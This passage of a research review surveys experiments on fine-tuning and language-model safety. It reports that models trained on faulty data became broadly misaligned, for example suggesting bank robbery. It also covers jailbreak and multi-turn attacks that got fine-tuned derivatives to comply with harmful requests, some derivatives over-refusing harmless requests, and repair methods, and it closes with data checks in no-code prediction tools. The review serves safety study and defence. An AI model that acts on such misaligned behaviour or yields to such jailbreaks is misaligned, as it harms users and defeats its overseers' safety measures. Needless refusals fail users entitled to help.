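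*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the model's rate of bad behaviour as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6% is the fairer figure, but even those questions were meant to bring out bad behaviour, so a customer asking about a delivery would probably see it less often.

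Two control sets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests, so insecure code alone did not seem to be enough. The damage came from examples in which the assistant gave insecure code to someone who had not asked for it.

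### Wrong advice, and which models it affects

Company data are more likely to contain wrong advice than sabotaged code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested the effect of wrong advice at OpenAI. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on any set of wrong answers misaligned GPT-4o more than training on insecure code did, while training on correct answers did not misalign it. After training on wrong advice about cars, one model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones and are also harder to spot.

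Some models are much more susceptible than others. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12, but the test included questions about safety and harm, so it partly measured what the training had taught directly. Seven of the 12 got worse on a separate test of truthfulness.

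Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open-weight models, some of them recent, on 13 training sets. They measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. If r is the share of answers showing a given misbehaviour, their score is

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

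A rise from 20% to 60% would give a score of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.08 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The last two were the newest models in the study, but their low averages may make them look safer than they are. Gemma 4 still scored 0.43 for deception, and Qwen3.8 may have scored low only because LoRA could not reach much of its unusual architecture.

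Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its vulnerability, but the largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, so they could not test whether models above 200 billion are more vulnerable. A builder can't assume that a small model is safe, because Ministral had the worst score with only 14 billion parameters. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score.

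### How much of the data has to be wrong

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed correct and faulty answers in different proportions, keeping each dataset at 6,000 rows. GPT-4o became mildly misaligned when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong. With code, this happened only when 75% of the answers were insecure.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o with code, finance, health and legal data. They conclude that safety drops dramatically when just 10% of the data are wrong. This contradicts their results, which are the better guide and show noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the data are wrong, and none at all for code.

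A smaller share of faulty examples was enough to affect other subjects in a model that handles images as well as text. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained Gemma3-4B on 1,500 photographs of faces paired with questions and racist answers. They then asked it about unrelated pictures and had another model rate its answers for misalignment from 0 (none) to 100. The average rose from 1 to 71 when all the training answers were racist, and to 39 when only 10% were.

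The 10% result calls for caution because Gulati and Raval report the same score and margin of error for a different experiment, so one of the two may be a copying mistake. They also counted only the worst of three answers to each question, and openly racist answers are not the kind of fault that gets into a company's records by accident. Their comparison of tests is more useful to a builder. After training with a small LoRA update, the model scored 39 on questions about pictures but only 1 on text questions, so anyone who tested it with text alone would have missed the problem.

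### Misbehaviour that ordinary questions miss

Mixing faulty rows with good ones can hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well on general questions and misbehaved only when something in the question resembled the faulty rows. When a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, none of its answers were misaligned, but when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% were.

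The same pattern appeared when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt told the model to answer in a template that looked like Python code, the rate was 22% with only 20% insecure code. Some misalignment appeared under this prompt with as little as 5% insecure code.

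Other results also suggest that standard questions miss some of the damage. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on insecure code. On average, the models showed no misalignment on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, but their score for discrimination rose by 0.18. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that an internal signal associated with misalignment grew when only 5% of the data were faulty, even though the score on their test questions was still zero.

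Reading the data does not reliably reveal the danger either. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave leading language models 100 rows from a training set and asked whether training on the set would increase a particular misbehaviour, such as deception. The best model did only somewhat better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.65, while a purpose-built system reached 0.80. Nobody tested people on this task, which is different from spotting wrong answers, something an expert in the subject may do well.

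### A general change of character

The leading explanation is that training on faulty examples strengthens a character trait the model has already learned. A language model learns from text by many kinds of people, including villains and cynics, so it can imitate them. If the training answers are bad advice, making the model slightly more like a malicious or sarcastic character raises the probability of all those answers at once. The model then also answers more like that character on other subjects, such as money, women and world domination.

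Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal state into millions of separate features, and compared the features before and after training on faulty data. One that they call the "toxic persona" was most active on speech by morally dubious characters. They then changed the model's state directly:

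h' = h + αv

Here h is the internal state at one layer, v is the direction of the feature and α is the strength of the change. A positive α made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and a negative α suppressed misalignment in the trained models. This is good evidence that the feature helps cause misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models, where strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

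The control sets fit this account, because a teacher who supplies insecure code for a class is not a malicious character. But the fit is imperfect, because when Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 on the classroom set, 7.1% of its answers to questions with similar classroom wording were misaligned.

Some researchers doubt that all the reported cases have the same cause. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), models trained on data with no malicious content gave misaligned answers about 5% of the time, as often as some models trained on deliberately bad data. Small rates may reflect general damage from fine-tuning. But such damage does not explain the much higher rates in other experiments, or the difference between models trained on correct and incorrect answers to the same questions.

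### Undoing the damage

A little good data can remove most of the visible misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to the original fault.

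Other results suggest that this repair is less complete than it looks. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good chat, 0.4% of its answers were still misaligned under the code-like prompt, compared with none from the original model. Gulati and Raval's image model improved only from 71 to 41 after about 2,000 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the answers. A model may therefore appear to recover when little has changed except the length of its answers.

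Stopping training early can prevent some of the damage. In five of the seven runs where training on insecure code misaligned an open-weight model, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier saved copy that was not yet misaligned but had already learned at least 90% of the task. Stopping early never worked for models trained on reckless medical advice. To use this method, a builder would have to test each saved copy for misbehaviour.

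### Ordinary company data

Real business records usually contain many good answers and a few honest mistakes. The closest test is in an appendix to the OpenAI paper, where Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed material written by people, including vulnerable code from public projects and wrong solutions to maths problems. Some of the models became misaligned, but they also became incoherent, and much the same happened to models trained on good human writing. Among the models that stayed coherent, the misalignment score was below 1%, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. The researchers do not rule out that human-written data could cause the effect.

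Mixing unrelated conversations into the training data does not reliably protect a model when the faulty examples are bad enough. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice. Adding ordinary conversations reduced their misalignment slightly in some cases, but the subject of the bad advice affected it far more.

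All these studies are deliberate experiments, and none documents a business that misaligned its chatbot by training it on company records. The nearest case they cite is Anthropic's work on models that learned to cheat in its production training environments, but that involved an AI developer and a different kind of training. The risk of emergent misalignment for non-expert builders is therefore inferred from such experiments. The evidence for it is weaker than for the loss of refusals, which researchers have measured with ordinary, unaltered datasets.

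### A clinic with 100 outdated answers

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a chatbot on 2,000 question-answer pairs, and 5% of the answers, or 100, are outdated. The published results translate into these numbers of rows:

| Result | Share of faulty data | Rows out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal warning signal grows (Wang and colleagues) | 5% | 100 |
| Misbehaviour on prompts that resemble the faulty rows (Dubiński and colleagues) | 5% | 100 |
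| Misbehaviour in an image model (Gulati and Raval) | 10% | 200 |
| Misbehaviour on general questions after subtly wrong health advice (Wang and colleagues) | 25% | 500 |
| Misbehaviour on general questions after insecure code (Wang and colleagues) | 75% | 1,500 |

The share of faulty rows in the clinic's data is a fifth of the share that misaligned a GPT-4o model trained on health advice. The clinic also has only 100 faulty rows, compared with 1,500, and it is unclear whether the share or the number matters more. The clinic's chatbot would probably behave normally on general questions.

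None of these experiments used outdated answers. If the character explanation is right, they should do less harm than reckless ones, because a conscientious doctor could have written them a few years ago. But the outdated answers may have something in common, such as an old vaccination schedule, and the model could then behave worse on questions about that subject than it does in general tests.

A more ordinary danger is that the chatbot will learn the outdated advice and repeat it. If patients ask about the same things as the training questions, roughly one answer in 20 could be out of date, even without emergent misalignment.

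The clinic's staff have an advantage over a machine-learning expert here because they can recognise old medical advice. If they read 60 randomly chosen rows, the chance of finding at least one outdated answer is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A sample of this size would probably reveal the problem, but it would not find all 100 outdated rows. The staff could then search for other answers on the same subject or from the same period, correct them before training, and test the finished chatbot with questions on that subject.

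## The safety of fine-tuned open models in circulation

The clinic's chatbot is hypothetical, and researchers made most of the language models described so far for their own experiments. But Hugging Face hosts thousands of fine-tuned models that people have published for others to use. These are derivatives, meaning models made by fine-tuning, merging or editing a released one. Tests of small samples suggest that derivatives are often less safe than the models they came from, though the loss of safety varies widely and some derivatives are safer.

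### A census of small models

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, counted the published derivatives of four small open-weight language models as of January 2026. They chose the models with the most fine-tuned versions among those with one to two billion parameters released since September 2024: Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma 3 1B, Qwen3-1.7B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model. They found 2,688 derivatives in total by searching Hugging Face's tags.

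Makers can describe a model on a page called a model card. Han and Takahashi kept the 1,298 derivatives whose cards contained certain words about fine-tuning or safety, and had a language model check what each card documented:

| Subject | Cards that document it | Share of 1,298 |
|---|---|---|
| The task | 1,067 | 82% |
| The training method | 1,060 | 82% |
| The training dataset | 362 | 28% |
| Safety | 147 | 11% |

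Only 65 model cards covered all four subjects. The standard for covering safety was also lenient, because any stated intention or measure counted, even if the maker had not tested the model. People who download a derivative will therefore usually learn its purpose but nothing about its safety.

Han and Takahashi hand-picked 12 of the 2,688 models, eight from the Llama family and four from the Qwen family, and sent them harmful requests from five public collections. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. A model's safety score is the percentage of requests it did not comply with, averaged over the five collections.

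The eight Llama models had an average score of 50.9, compared with 55.8 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the version that Meta trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. One of the eight was a model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals, and its card still counted as documenting safety. These are the other seven:

| Model | Purpose | Change in safety score | Difference in weights |
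|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Meta's version before instruction training | −17.5 | 18.3% |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation | −14.2 | 18.3% |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling other software | −5.7 | 1.3% |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | 18.3% |
| CyberXP Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | 3.8% |
| APIGen-FC | Calling other software | −1.1 | 0.9% |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | +6.2 | 2.4% |

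The last column compares one matrix from the middle of each model with the same matrix in the Instruct version. This comparison suggests that fine-tuning did not cause most of the average fall. The first model in the table is the base model from which Meta made the Instruct version, so it had no refusals from that training to lose. Aegis and code-instruct differ from the Instruct version by exactly as much as the base model does, so their makers probably started from the base model too. The four models that apparently started from the Instruct version lost an average of only 0.6 points.

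A beginner could easily pick the version without safety training from a menu, because its name differs from the other only by lacking the word "Instruct". Reading the model card may not help either. Aegis's maker trained it on a content-safety dataset, but it scored far below the Instruct version. Vikhr was the only model in the table that got safer, and its card has no safety note.

The four Qwen derivatives were slightly safer on average than the original, scoring 64.7 against 64.0, but a programming model lost 13 points and a software-calling model gained 18. All four also refused more harmless requests. The software-calling model's score for accepting such requests fell by 30 points, so its safety gain seems to come partly from refusing more requests of all kinds.

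Among eight larger derivatives, the average safety score rose by 1.4 points for models based on Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 2.3 points for those based on Qwen3.5-27B. All these scores are rough, since all three judges agreed on only 22% of about 276,000 answers. One Qwen derivative that its maker had trained on harmful data scored only 2.7 points below the original, so the test may miss real differences.

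### Ten derivatives and their originals

In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a clearer loss of safety. They took ten published derivatives, each from a different original model, and sent 1,000 jailbreak prompts to each derivative and its original. A jailbreak disguises a harmful request, for example as role play, so that a model is less likely to refuse it.

| Original model | Purpose of the derivative | Harmful compliance, original | Harmful compliance, derivative |
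|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Russian | 40.5% | 32.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical consultation | 54.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Financial reasoning | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Role play | 58.1% | 74.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoning, science and maths | 25.7% | 58.0% |
| Phi-4 | Clinical medicine | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2B | Japanese | 22.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 7B | Korean | 34.0% | 38.6% |
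| Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Maths | 50.9% | 61.1% |
| Average | | 44.5% | 53.8% |

Nine of the ten derivatives were less safe than the original. If fine-tuning were as likely to improve a model's safety as to reduce it, nine or more would get worse only about 1% of the time (11/1024). The exception is the Russian model, Vikhr, which was also the one that improved in Han and Takahashi's Llama sample. Two teams using different prompts and judges found this improvement, so it is probably real.

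The average rise of 9.3 points drops to 6.8 without Phi-4-mini. Some of these derivatives may have started from versions without safety training, which would make fine-tuning look more damaging than it was.

The percentages depend heavily on which model judges the answers. When Behrouzi and colleagues had another language model judge the original models, the average harmful compliance rate was 17.0% instead of 44.5%. The comparison between original and derivative is more reliable than either percentage because the same judge scored both. But ten models are too few to estimate how much safety a typical derivative loses.

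### Medical language models

In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested medical models with conversations instead of single requests. They had language models write harmful requests that break the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines, then spread each request over three questions. In one example, the user opens with a harmless academic question, moves to a fictional scenario and ends with an explicitly harmful request. Two language models scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

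The 22 models that Liu and colleagues tested included two versions of Qwen3 that the developer Intelligent Internet had fine-tuned for medicine. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 4.50, compared with 5.60 for its original, and the version with 32 billion scored 4.85, compared with 6.40. Each model faced 2,345 conversations, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. The larger model's score fell more, which is evidence that fragility is not limited to very small models.

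The Japanese language was probably not the cause. Liu and colleagues also tested six medical models in English, and all six did worse than in Japanese. They counted a conversation as a pass if every answer scored above 2. The models passed 14% to 36% of the conversations in Japanese and 8% to 16% in English.

Fine-tuning can also make a medical model less reliable without making it answer harmful requests. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) compared Qwen3-8B with a version fine-tuned on medical exam questions and dialogues. In one test, the patient's account contradicted the clinical findings. For example, a patient denied drinking when blood tests suggested alcohol damage. Of the judgements each model had got right without the contradiction, the original model reversed 9 of 33 (27%) and the medical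 version reversed 14 of 28 (50%).

The medical version was also less consistent when details such as the patient's sex, age or home area changed, giving consistent results for 27 of 40 pairs of patients, compared with 34 for the original. With so few cases, both differences could be due to chance. Shen and colleagues report statistically significant results for the medical version, but those tests compare it with its own answers to the simpler cases or with other companies' models, not with the original Qwen3-8B. Still, neither fault would have appeared in a test on tidy case notes, from which all seven models in the study extracted at least 92% of the relevant facts.

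In the widest comparison of medical models with their originals, medical fine-tuning brought no significant overall safety benefit. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 language models, 14 of them medical versions of general ones, in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or push a patient out of bed, and counted how often its response broke medical ethics.

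That result does not show that medical fine-tuning was harmless. The median open-weight model violated medical ethics in response to 73% of the instructions, so many of the original models may have refused too few for fine-tuning to lower the number much. Nakao and Takemoto found that size and release date mattered most among the open-weight models, and that larger and newer ones did better. The choice of original model may therefore affect a medical chatbot's safety more than the fine-tuning does.

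These results suggest that builders can avoid the loss of safety. Vikhr became safer in two independent tests, and several of the other Llama derivatives lost only a point or two. Nobody has established what their makers did differently. Vikhr's model card describes ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so an unusual training method does not seem to explain the difference.

### What these models reveal about novices

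Specialists made many of the models in these studies. NVIDIA published one of the larger derivatives that Han and Takahashi tested, and Google made MedGemma, one of the medical models in the robot study. Han and Takahashi also chose their sample from well-documented models. Their first filter removed just over half of the 2,688 derivatives, probably including most of the hurried uploads by beginners.

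The results therefore show what fine-tuning does to a model, often when experienced developers do it. A novice could get worse results by starting from the wrong version or copying a high learning rate from a forum. But a novice who trains a small LoRA adapter on a few hundred rows may change the model much less than a company that trains on a large medical dataset. No study has compared models fine-tuned with no-code tools to models fine-tuned by programmers.

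### Adding safety examples to the training data

The simplest repair adds the missing lesson to the training data:

1. Collect harmful requests and pair each with a refusal.
2. Add ordinary questions with helpful answers, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything.
3. Mix these rows with the builder's own and train as usual.
4. Test the model on the builder's task and on harmful requests that were not in the training data.

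This adds a second sum to the training objective, for the harmful requests h and their refusals r:

Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ) + Σⱼ log p(rⱼ | hⱼ)

The first sum, over the builder's own questions and answers, does not reward refusals, but the second does.

A few safety examples may be enough. Guo and colleagues restored lost refusals with only ten, whereas extra safety training before fine-tuning had not protected those refusals. Safety examples therefore seem to work best during or after fine-tuning. Behrouzi and colleagues retrained ten original models on a much larger set of 20,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half ordinary questions. Harmful compliance with jailbreaks fell from 44.5% to 1.0% when they changed all the weights, and to 7.6% with a very small LoRA correction. They did not mix in examples for another task, so these figures do not measure how well safety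 examples work alongside a builder's data.

The builder needs training examples that suit the job. A pharmacist's chatbot should answer questions about overdoses, but a general collection of refusals could teach it to refuse them.

### Adding a ready-made safety adapter

An adapter is a small set of corrections, such as a LoRA update, stored separately from the model. A specialist could make a safety adapter once and let many builders add it to their own fine-tuned versions of the same model. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, make one as follows:

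1. They take a safety-trained model and make a copy with weakened refusals.
2. They train a LoRA adapter that makes the copy behave like the safe model again. Ordinary questions in the training data protect its other abilities.
3. They keep the adapter's corrections only in the layers that respond most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones.
4. They attach these corrections to a model that somebody has fine-tuned for another task.
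5. They use a few safety examples to set the strength of the correction in each layer.

For each chosen layer, the new weights are

W' = W + α × BA

where W is the fine-tuned model's matrix, BA is the ready-made safety correction and α is its strength. Step 5 adjusts only α, one number per layer, so it cannot overwrite what the builder's model has learned, though adding BA can still affect it.

Wang and colleagues tested SafeGene on five models, each fine-tuned for four tasks, such as sorting news articles and recognising whether a film review is positive. The average harmful compliance rate was 32.2% before fine-tuning, 39.9% after it and 28.4% with the SafeGene adapter. The adapter barely changed average task accuracy, which went from 90.06% to 90.12%. This small rise came from an unexplained six-point jump in one combination of model and task. In the other 19, accuracy fell by an average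 of about 0.25 points, which most builders would accept.

According to the main judge, the repaired models still answered more than a quarter of the harmful requests. A second judge counted far fewer harmful answers from one of the models but found a larger improvement, from 80 of 2,400 answers before the repair to 11 after it. The accuracy scores come from four tasks that involve choosing from a short list of answers, so they do not measure whether a chatbot would still write useful advice.

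Han and Takahashi tried a different adapter on the eight Llama models in their sample, which they calculated from the safety-trained original in a minute or two, without further training. The average safety score rose from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original's 55.8. The score for general knowledge and reasoning stayed at 7.3, and the score for accepting harmless requests fell from 30.0 to 27.9. But three of the eight models did worse overall, and the average safety gain could turn into a loss if only one of the three judges was used.

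Repairing a model's safety can also do more harm than the original fault. Han and Takahashi tested a rival method that adjusts a model's internal state while it runs. It raised the safety score to 56.6 but cut the score for accepting harmless requests from 30.0 to 16.2 and the knowledge score from 7.3 to 1.1. A builder who measured only refusals would have missed both of these losses.

### Retuning selected neurons

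Behrouzi and colleagues retrain only the parts of a model that seem to recognise harmful requests. A neuron here is one output of a matrix inside the model, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. NeST, their method, works in two stages. The first stage uses the original, safety-trained model:

1. Send it harmful and harmless prompts and record the strongest activation of each neuron.
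2. In each layer, fit a simple formula that predicts from the activations whether a prompt is harmful.
3. Select the neurons with unusually large positive weights in that formula.
4. Group the selected neurons that respond to similar prompts.

The second stage retrains the derivative. It has the same structure as the original, so the list of neurons and groups still applies. Training adds one shared correction to all the neurons in a group:

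wᵢ' = wᵢ + u_g

Here wᵢ is the column of weights that feeds neuron i, and u_g is the correction for its group g. All other weights stay fixed. Behrouzi and colleagues train the corrections on the same 20,000 examples of refusals and ordinary answers. On average, they train 0.4 million numbers per model, compared with 7.6 billion if they changed every weight. They then add the corrections into the model, so it runs at the same speed as before.

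The repair reduced the average harmful compliance rate of the ten published derivatives from 53.8% to 0.8% on the same jailbreak prompts that had revealed the loss of safety. No derivative stayed above 1.6%. The training used only direct harmful requests, so the models had not simply memorised the test. However, both sets of prompts came from the same public collection, which may have made the test easier.

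Behrouzi and colleagues report general ability scores for the original models before and after applying the method. Average accuracy fell from 61.2% to 60.3% on school maths, from 74.0% to 69.1% on science questions and from 60.9% to 57.2% on a broad knowledge exam. They do not report scores on the tasks the derivatives were built for, so it is unknown whether the repaired medical model still gives good medical advice or the Korean model still writes good Korean. The retuned original models refused only 0.9% of harmless questions, but those were reasoning questions that would rarely sound dangerous.

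NeST's 0.8% and SafeGene's 28.4% are not directly comparable because the teams used different models, requests and judges. Both teams tested repaired models on single requests, so a user who works up to a harmful request over several messages, as in the Japanese benchmark, might still get an answer.

### Who would apply a repair

No-code fine-tuning tools do not appear to switch on any of these repairs by default. The researchers did not design the repairs for beginners either. Behrouzi and colleagues expect the model provider to apply NeST. Han and Takahashi intend their repair for model providers, auditors and compliance teams, and plan to control the release of their adapters because people could misuse them.

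A beginner might instead add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to behave responsibly. Nakao and Takemoto tested such a reminder on the least safe models in the robot study. It reduced violations only modestly, and they remained too frequent for clinical use.

The makers of no-code tools are in a much better position to help. A tool already has a record of which original model the builder chose, so it could select the matching adapter or list of neurons. It could also mix safety examples into the builder's table before training. The builder would not need to understand the method. The tool would still have to test the result on harmful requests, harmless requests and the builder's own task, since some repairs improve results on one of these while worsening them on another. For a pharmacist or a locksmith, it would also need a way to adjust which requests the model refuses.

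An automatic repair would use some of the tool maker's computing time and probably bring complaints about unnecessary refusals. Customers would see the refusals but rarely the harm prevented, so a company may have little commercial reason to turn the repair on. Legal duties could give some companies a reason to do so.

### Does easier fine-tuning make models less safe overall?

Developers test their models for safety before release, but the results do not carry over to derivatives. Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini complied with almost the same share of jailbreaks, 25.2% and 25.7%. Their derivatives complied with 39.9% and 58.0%, a difference nobody could have predicted from the originals' scores. Han and Takahashi found 3,353 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B alone. Easier tools will probably increase the number of derivatives, and most of their makers are unlikely to repeat the safety tests.

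If the developer of an open-weight model finds that fine-tuning on harmless data easily removes the model's refusals, it can publish a more resistant version, but it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded or the derivatives they have made. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers can at least withdraw an unsafe one.

Many derivatives do useful work better than the originals. The models in these studies include ones for Russian, Japanese, Korean, medicine and finance. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Open weights also let independent researchers check and repair models. Behrouzi and colleagues could not have retuned the ten derivatives with access only through a company's website.

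Openness does not by itself make a model unsafe. In the test with contradictory patients, DeepSeek's open-weight model reversed 6% of its correct judgements, while OpenAI's closed GPT-5 reversed 27%. In the robot study, the median violation rate was higher for open models (73%) than for closed ones (24%), but size explains part of that gap, because some of the open models had fewer than a billion parameters and small models did worse.

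The harm also depends on what a model can do. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 16.9 out of 100 on Han and Takahashi's test of knowledge and reasoning. A model that weak would be little help to someone planning a serious attack, even if it never refused, but it could still insult a customer or give a patient dangerous advice. Limited capability becomes a weaker defence of open release as open models improve.

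As a rough illustration, suppose a shop's chatbot receives 10,000 messages a month, and ten of them are jailbreaks like those in the test of ten derivatives. At the average rates, the original model would give harmful answers to between four and five of these, and the derivative to between five and six, so fine-tuning would add about one harmful answer a month. Most of the harmful answers would occur even with the original model, so choosing a safer original could help more than repairing the derivative. With the Phi-4-mini derivative, however, fine-tuning would more than double the number of harmful answers.

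The evidence for concern about untested derivatives is stronger than the evidence that easier fine-tuning has made AI less safe overall. The broader claim also depends on how many people use the less safe derivatives, what they would have used instead, and how much harm comes from answers the original models would have refused to give. The census counted models, not users, and none of these studies measured harm outside a test. Hugging Face could run a standard set of harmful and harmless requests on each new derivative and show the results on its model card beside those for the original. This would not stop anyone from publishing an unsafe model, but it would help a beginner choosing between two medical chatbots see whether one had stopped refusing harmful requests.

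## Automatic data checks in no-code prediction tools

Several no-code prediction tools check a builder's data automatically, whereas no-code fine-tuning tools do not appear to test refusals. The extent of these data checks varies widely. DataRobot, which sells AutoML software, removes the most suspicious columns by default, while Google gives users written advice about them. The table covers DataRobot, Google's AutoML for tables, Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning and Amazon's SageMaker Canvas.

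| Check | Platform | On by default? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns that predict the outcome too well | DataRobot | Yes | Warns about some and removes the worst |
| | Canvas | No, the builder requests a report | Lists them |
| | Google | No | Written advice only |
| Class imbalance | Azure | Yes, with automatic data preparation | Warns |
| | DataRobot | Yes, for yes-or-no outcomes | Keeps the class ratio similar in every set |
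| | Canvas | No, the builder requests a report | Lists it |
| | Google | No | Training fails if the test set has no rare cases |
| Group split | Google, DataRobot | No | The builder has to set it up |
| Time split | Google | Only for forecasting | The newest rows form the test set |
| Drift after release | DataRobot | Yes | Shows a dashboard; emails need setting up |
| | Google, Azure | No | Sends alerts once the builder sets it up |

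### Rare classes, groups and duplicates

Azure automatically warns about rare classes. Microsoft's *Evaluate and compare models* lists three checks for classification, which look for unbalanced classes, missing values and columns with many different values, such as customer numbers. Each check returns "Passed", "Done" (Azure changed the data) or "Alerted". In a forum answer, Microsoft (2020) put the threshold for imbalance at 5% of rows in the rarer class.

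For yes-or-no questions, DataRobot by default splits the data so that every set has about the same share of rare cases, according to its *Advanced experiment setup*. Google's tool does not, and Google Cloud warns that training fails if no rare cases land in the test set. Retraining on the same data won't help, because the tool always splits it the same way. Though inconvenient, the failure prevents a builder from relying on a score that includes no rare cases.

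Google and DataRobot both let a builder keep all of a patient's rows together. In Google's tool, the builder adds a column that marks every row for training, validation or testing. The builder can also mark only the test rows, and the tool then divides the rest between training and validation. The test score is still sound if the builder has put all of each test patient's rows in the test set, but other patients can end up in both training and validation, so the tool may choose the wrong version of the model.

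DataRobot makes it easier to keep each patient's rows in the same partition, because the builder only has to pick the column that identifies the patient. However, DataRobot's *Partitioning* advises generally leaving the default split, which is poor advice for a table with several rows per patient. The software also requires a group column to have at least three times as many distinct values as there are cross-validation folds. With the default five folds, that means 15 values, so a builder who groups by hospital and has data from only eight would get an error message. A separate option called "Partition Feature" solves this, but a beginner might go back to the default instead.

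Group splits are easy to get wrong. DataRobot's *Data partitioning and validation* gives an example meant to keep each US state's loans together, but it puts one Indiana loan in the training set and another in the holdout set.

Neither Azure's three checks nor DataRobot's standard ones cover duplicate rows. Google's old image tool did check for copied images, as the Bern experiment showed.

Canvas users can ask for a data report from Data Wrangler, Amazon's data-preparation tool. According to Packt's *Insights and data quality*, the report covers class imbalance and leaking columns, and can run on a sample of the data. AWS's *SageMaker Canvas unlocks no-code ML and data preparation at petabyte-scale* (2024) gives the maximum sample size as 200,000 rows. A sample of that size is enough to find a leaking column, but not repeated rows. If a table has 10 million rows, the sample contains 2% of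 them, and the chance that it includes both a row and its only copy is 0.02², or one in 2,500.

### Columns that predict the outcome too well

DataRobot scores how well each column predicts the outcome on its own. The score, a normalised Gini coefficient, is about 0 for a useless column and 1 for a perfect one. Under DataRobot's *Data quality checks*, a column that scores above 0.85 gets a yellow warning, and one that scores above 0.975 is left out of automatic training. The software does not remove the column if the builder has made a custom list of columns.

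For a yes-or-no outcome, the normalised Gini coefficient is

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

so DataRobot warns at an AUC of about 0.93 and removes the column at about 0.99.

Such a check could catch the survival column in the altered stroke table from the study of beginners. That column is blank for everyone without a stroke. If the software treats a blank as a separate value, the column scores 1 and DataRobot removes it.

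The body mass index (BMI) column would probably get through. About 80% of the stroke patients have a blank BMI, and nobody else does. Suppose the BMI values that remain reveal nothing about strokes. A randomly chosen stroke patient then ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one whenever the BMI is blank, and half the time otherwise:

AUC = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The Gini score is therefore 0.8, just below the threshold for a warning.

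Other companies set very different thresholds. One Model, whose software predicts outcomes such as which staff will leave, trains a small model on each column. It marks the column as suspicious if that model's AUC is above 0.7 and drops it above 0.85, so it would drop the BMI column. H2O.ai's product would keep it, because its default threshold for dropping a column is 0.999, according to *Data leakage and shift detection in Driverless AI*.

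A strict threshold will also remove legitimate predictors. In an example from Google Cloud, a shop wants to predict tomorrow's ice cream sales. Tomorrow's measured temperature is a leak because the shop won't know it in time, but today's forecast for tomorrow is fine to use. If forecasts are accurate, the two columns contain nearly the same numbers and get nearly the same score. The check could therefore flag both columns if sales depend heavily on the weather, or miss both if they depend on it only moderately. No threshold can separate the columns, because the difference is when the shop learns each number.

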